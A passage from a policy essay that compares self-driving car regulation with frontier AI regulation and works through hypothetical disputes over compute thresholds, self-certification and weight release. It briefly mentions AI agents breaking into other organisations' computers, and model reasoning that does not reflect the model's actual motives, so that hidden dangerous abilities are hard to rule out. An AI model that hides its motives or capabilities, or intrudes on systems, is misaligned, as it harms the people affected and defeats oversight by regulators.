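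Having few developers can help enforcement, but it can also make it harder to suspend one of them. The DMV could suspend Cruise while Waymo carried on serving San Francisco. If hospitals, banks and government offices have built their work around one developer's model, a suspension hurts all of them, and the developer will make sure officials know it. Barry and Pollman describe "regulatory entrepreneurs" that try to become too big to ban, and the largest AI companies may have done so without trying.

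It would therefore be much easier to stop a new model than one already in use. Officials could refuse permission for the new model while customers kept using the old one, just as the DMV let Waymo keep driving on city streets.

### What people who know cars conclude about AI

Missy Cummings, an engineer who has served as NHTSA's senior safety adviser, drew five lessons for AI in her IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She argued that automation moves human error from driving to programming, that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict, and that its statistical guesses are no substitute for judgement under uncertainty. She added that models need constant maintenance and that one stalled car can affect a whole city's traffic.

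Cummings wants agencies to define reasonable operating boundaries for AI and issue permits accordingly. But she called it irresponsible to demand a ban, "or even a pause, on AI". She attributed weak regulation partly to industry pressure and partly to a shortage of officials who understand the technology. The six premises don't cover this shortage. An authority could see the training run, control the chips and have the courage to act, and still approve a dangerous model because nobody on its staff could interpret the test results.

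Her 2023 essay contrasted language models, which may give people nonsense, with self-driving cars, which can kill them. That contrast is weaker now because AI agents have since broken into other organisations' computers.

Philip Koopman told Congress in 2023 that existing rules placed no meaningful limits on companies developing fully autonomous vehicles, and that those companies had significant incentives to cut corners (*Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*). He has since said on a podcast that the lessons from robotaxis apply to anything with AI in it (Center for Auto Safety, *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*).

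The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, draws almost the opposite lesson from the same cars. *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that the technology could bring large safety gains, and that "Real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance." The institute objects to the more than 1,500 AI proposals pending across the country and expects many of them to be contradictory and costly.

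Koopman also wants real-world results, and his recommendations to cities included reports of injuries, crashes and broken traffic rules. So the disagreement is mostly about what companies should be allowed to do before those results are available, and for the worst risks the arithmetic supports his side. If something has not happened in n independent trials, its rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. A robotaxi company would therefore need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no worse, and a large fleet can eventually drive that far.

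Suppose a model has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Ruling out a risk that high would take 300 years of use without a catastrophe. R Street's principle works well for frequent, small harms, such as bad advice from a chatbot, where companies can collect results quickly and correct mistakes. It doesn't help regulators with harms so severe that even one is unacceptable.

### Three disputes that have not happened yet

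*A developer says that its model is below the threshold.* Suppose a law requires a licence to release any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and keeps it for internal use. It then uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a smaller model on the large one's answers, and sells the smaller model without a licence. The regulator replies that the computing behind those answers also counts towards the threshold.

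Uber made a similar argument when it said its cars weren't autonomous. Here the amount of computation would be easy to check from the cloud company's bills, since 7 × 10^25 operations take about two million chip-days, so the dispute would be over what the wording covers. The regulator could borrow Bryant Walker Smith's reply to Uber and point out that the threshold would mean very little if a developer could avoid it by keeping the big model in-house.

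The outcome depends mainly on whether the model can keep running during the dispute. If the regulator can order cloud companies to stop running it until a court decides, the dispute may last only about a week, as Uber's did in San Francisco. If the regulator has to win in court first, the developer could be selling a newer model before the judge rules on the old one.

*A developer certifies its own model and answers the regulator confidentially.* Suppose now that the law prohibits models from giving an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developer declares that its model complies and releases it. When the regulator sends questions, the developer asks for another month, then answers under oath and marks everything confidential.

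Tesla did much the same with the Cybercab, but this regulator is in a worse position than NHTSA. Anyone who looks inside a Cybercab can see that it has no brake pedal, but testers may fail to draw out a dangerous ability that an AI model has, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that the ability is absent. The model's written reasoning can't rule it out either. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research by Anthropic and others has shown that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's actual motives.

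The developer would also have a better excuse for secrecy than Tesla, because a detailed account of which weapons questions the model answered might help someone build the weapon. Publishing that account would be a mistake, but government testers could read it and repeat the tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) based its principles on "trust but verify", whereas self-certification relies on trust without verification.

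*A developer publishes its weights the day before an order.* On 3 March, evaluators tell the regulator that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks with little human help. The regulator tells the developer that it will issue an order on 5 March. On 4 March, the developer posts the weights publicly online. When the order arrives, the developer takes down the file and shuts off its servers within a minute. The developer has fully complied with the order, but thousands of people already have copies of the model.

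The threat of punishment could in many cases prevent a developer from publishing a model's weights. Publication is almost certain to be detected, so a fine would only have to exceed what the developer gained. A company with shareholders and a large business to lose would probably keep the weights to itself. The threat would be less likely to deter a startup about to go bankrupt, or a founder who sincerely believed that everyone should have the model.

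The regulator's worst mistake in this story is giving two days' notice. California generally gives a robotaxi company 30 days' notice before suspending its permit, which is reasonable when the company can do little in that time except keep driving. An AI developer could use the notice period to publish its model's weights, so the order has to come before the hearing. It would be better still if the law already forbade publishing without approval, so that the developer could not lawfully post the file on 3 March. If the developer broke that law, prosecutors could punish the people responsible, but the model would stay on other people's drives.
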